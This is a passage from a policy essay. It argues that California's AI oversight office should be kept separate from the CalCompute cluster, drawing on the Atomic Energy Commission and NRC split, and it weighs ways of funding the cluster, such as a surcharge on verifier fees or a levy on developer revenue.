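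Both men may be right about the state as a whole, but that doesn't mean one office should do both jobs. Suppose that office gives a start-up 500,000 free chip-hours, worth $1.5 million, and the start-up grows into a frontier developer. Officials who have cited the company as proof that their program works would then have to decide whether its safety evidence is deficient.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had this problem on a much larger scale. From 1954 it both encouraged civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry, and some of its own experts doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of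 Energy.

The NRC inherited much of its staff from its predecessor, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the agency despite the split. A separate regulator can also become too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

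The regulator still had technical help after the separation. Congress gave the NRC its own research office, and the NRC has paid the national laboratories for studies ever since, even though they belong to the side of government that promotes nuclear power. California could copy this arrangement by leaving the cluster with the University of California, the preference stated in SB 53, and giving the oversight office a contract for a fixed number of hours on isolated machines. The university should have no say in what the office tests and should refuse donations for the cluster from the companies whose models the office examines.

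Separating the two offices would not remove every conflict of interest. In June 2026, Newsom announced that state agencies could use Anthropic's Claude at half price, StateScoop reports. A state that saves money on a company's products has another reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Whether developers should pay for the machines

The agency's November report recommends paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to verifiers. The recommendation has no legal force until legislators pass a bill adopting it. According to CalMatters, they could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding the cluster during his campaign.

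If developers paid verifiers $60 million a year, as in the earlier pooled fund, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $6 million. At $3 per chip per hour, that would rent about 228 chips all year. Those chips would cover a great deal of official testing and some research, but they would meet little of the demand from California's universities and start-ups.

A surcharge on verifiers' fees would also penalize thoroughness. A developer would owe $1.2 million on a careful examination that cost $12 million, but only $300,000 on a quick one that cost $3 million. If verification stayed voluntary, as it is under SB 813, a developer could avoid the charge by not having its models examined. A levy based on revenue would avoid both problems.

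Developers should pay for the computing that officials or verifiers use to examine their models, since that is an ordinary cost of oversight. Charging them for start-ups' computing is much harder to justify, because it would make them subsidize possible competitors and because a court might well treat the charge as a tax under California's limits on regulatory fees. Taxes should pay for the computing used by start-ups and general university research. Safety research could reasonably count as a regulatory cost if it produces a better test for the office, but not if it studies AI in general, so the cluster's operator should record which projects use its hours.
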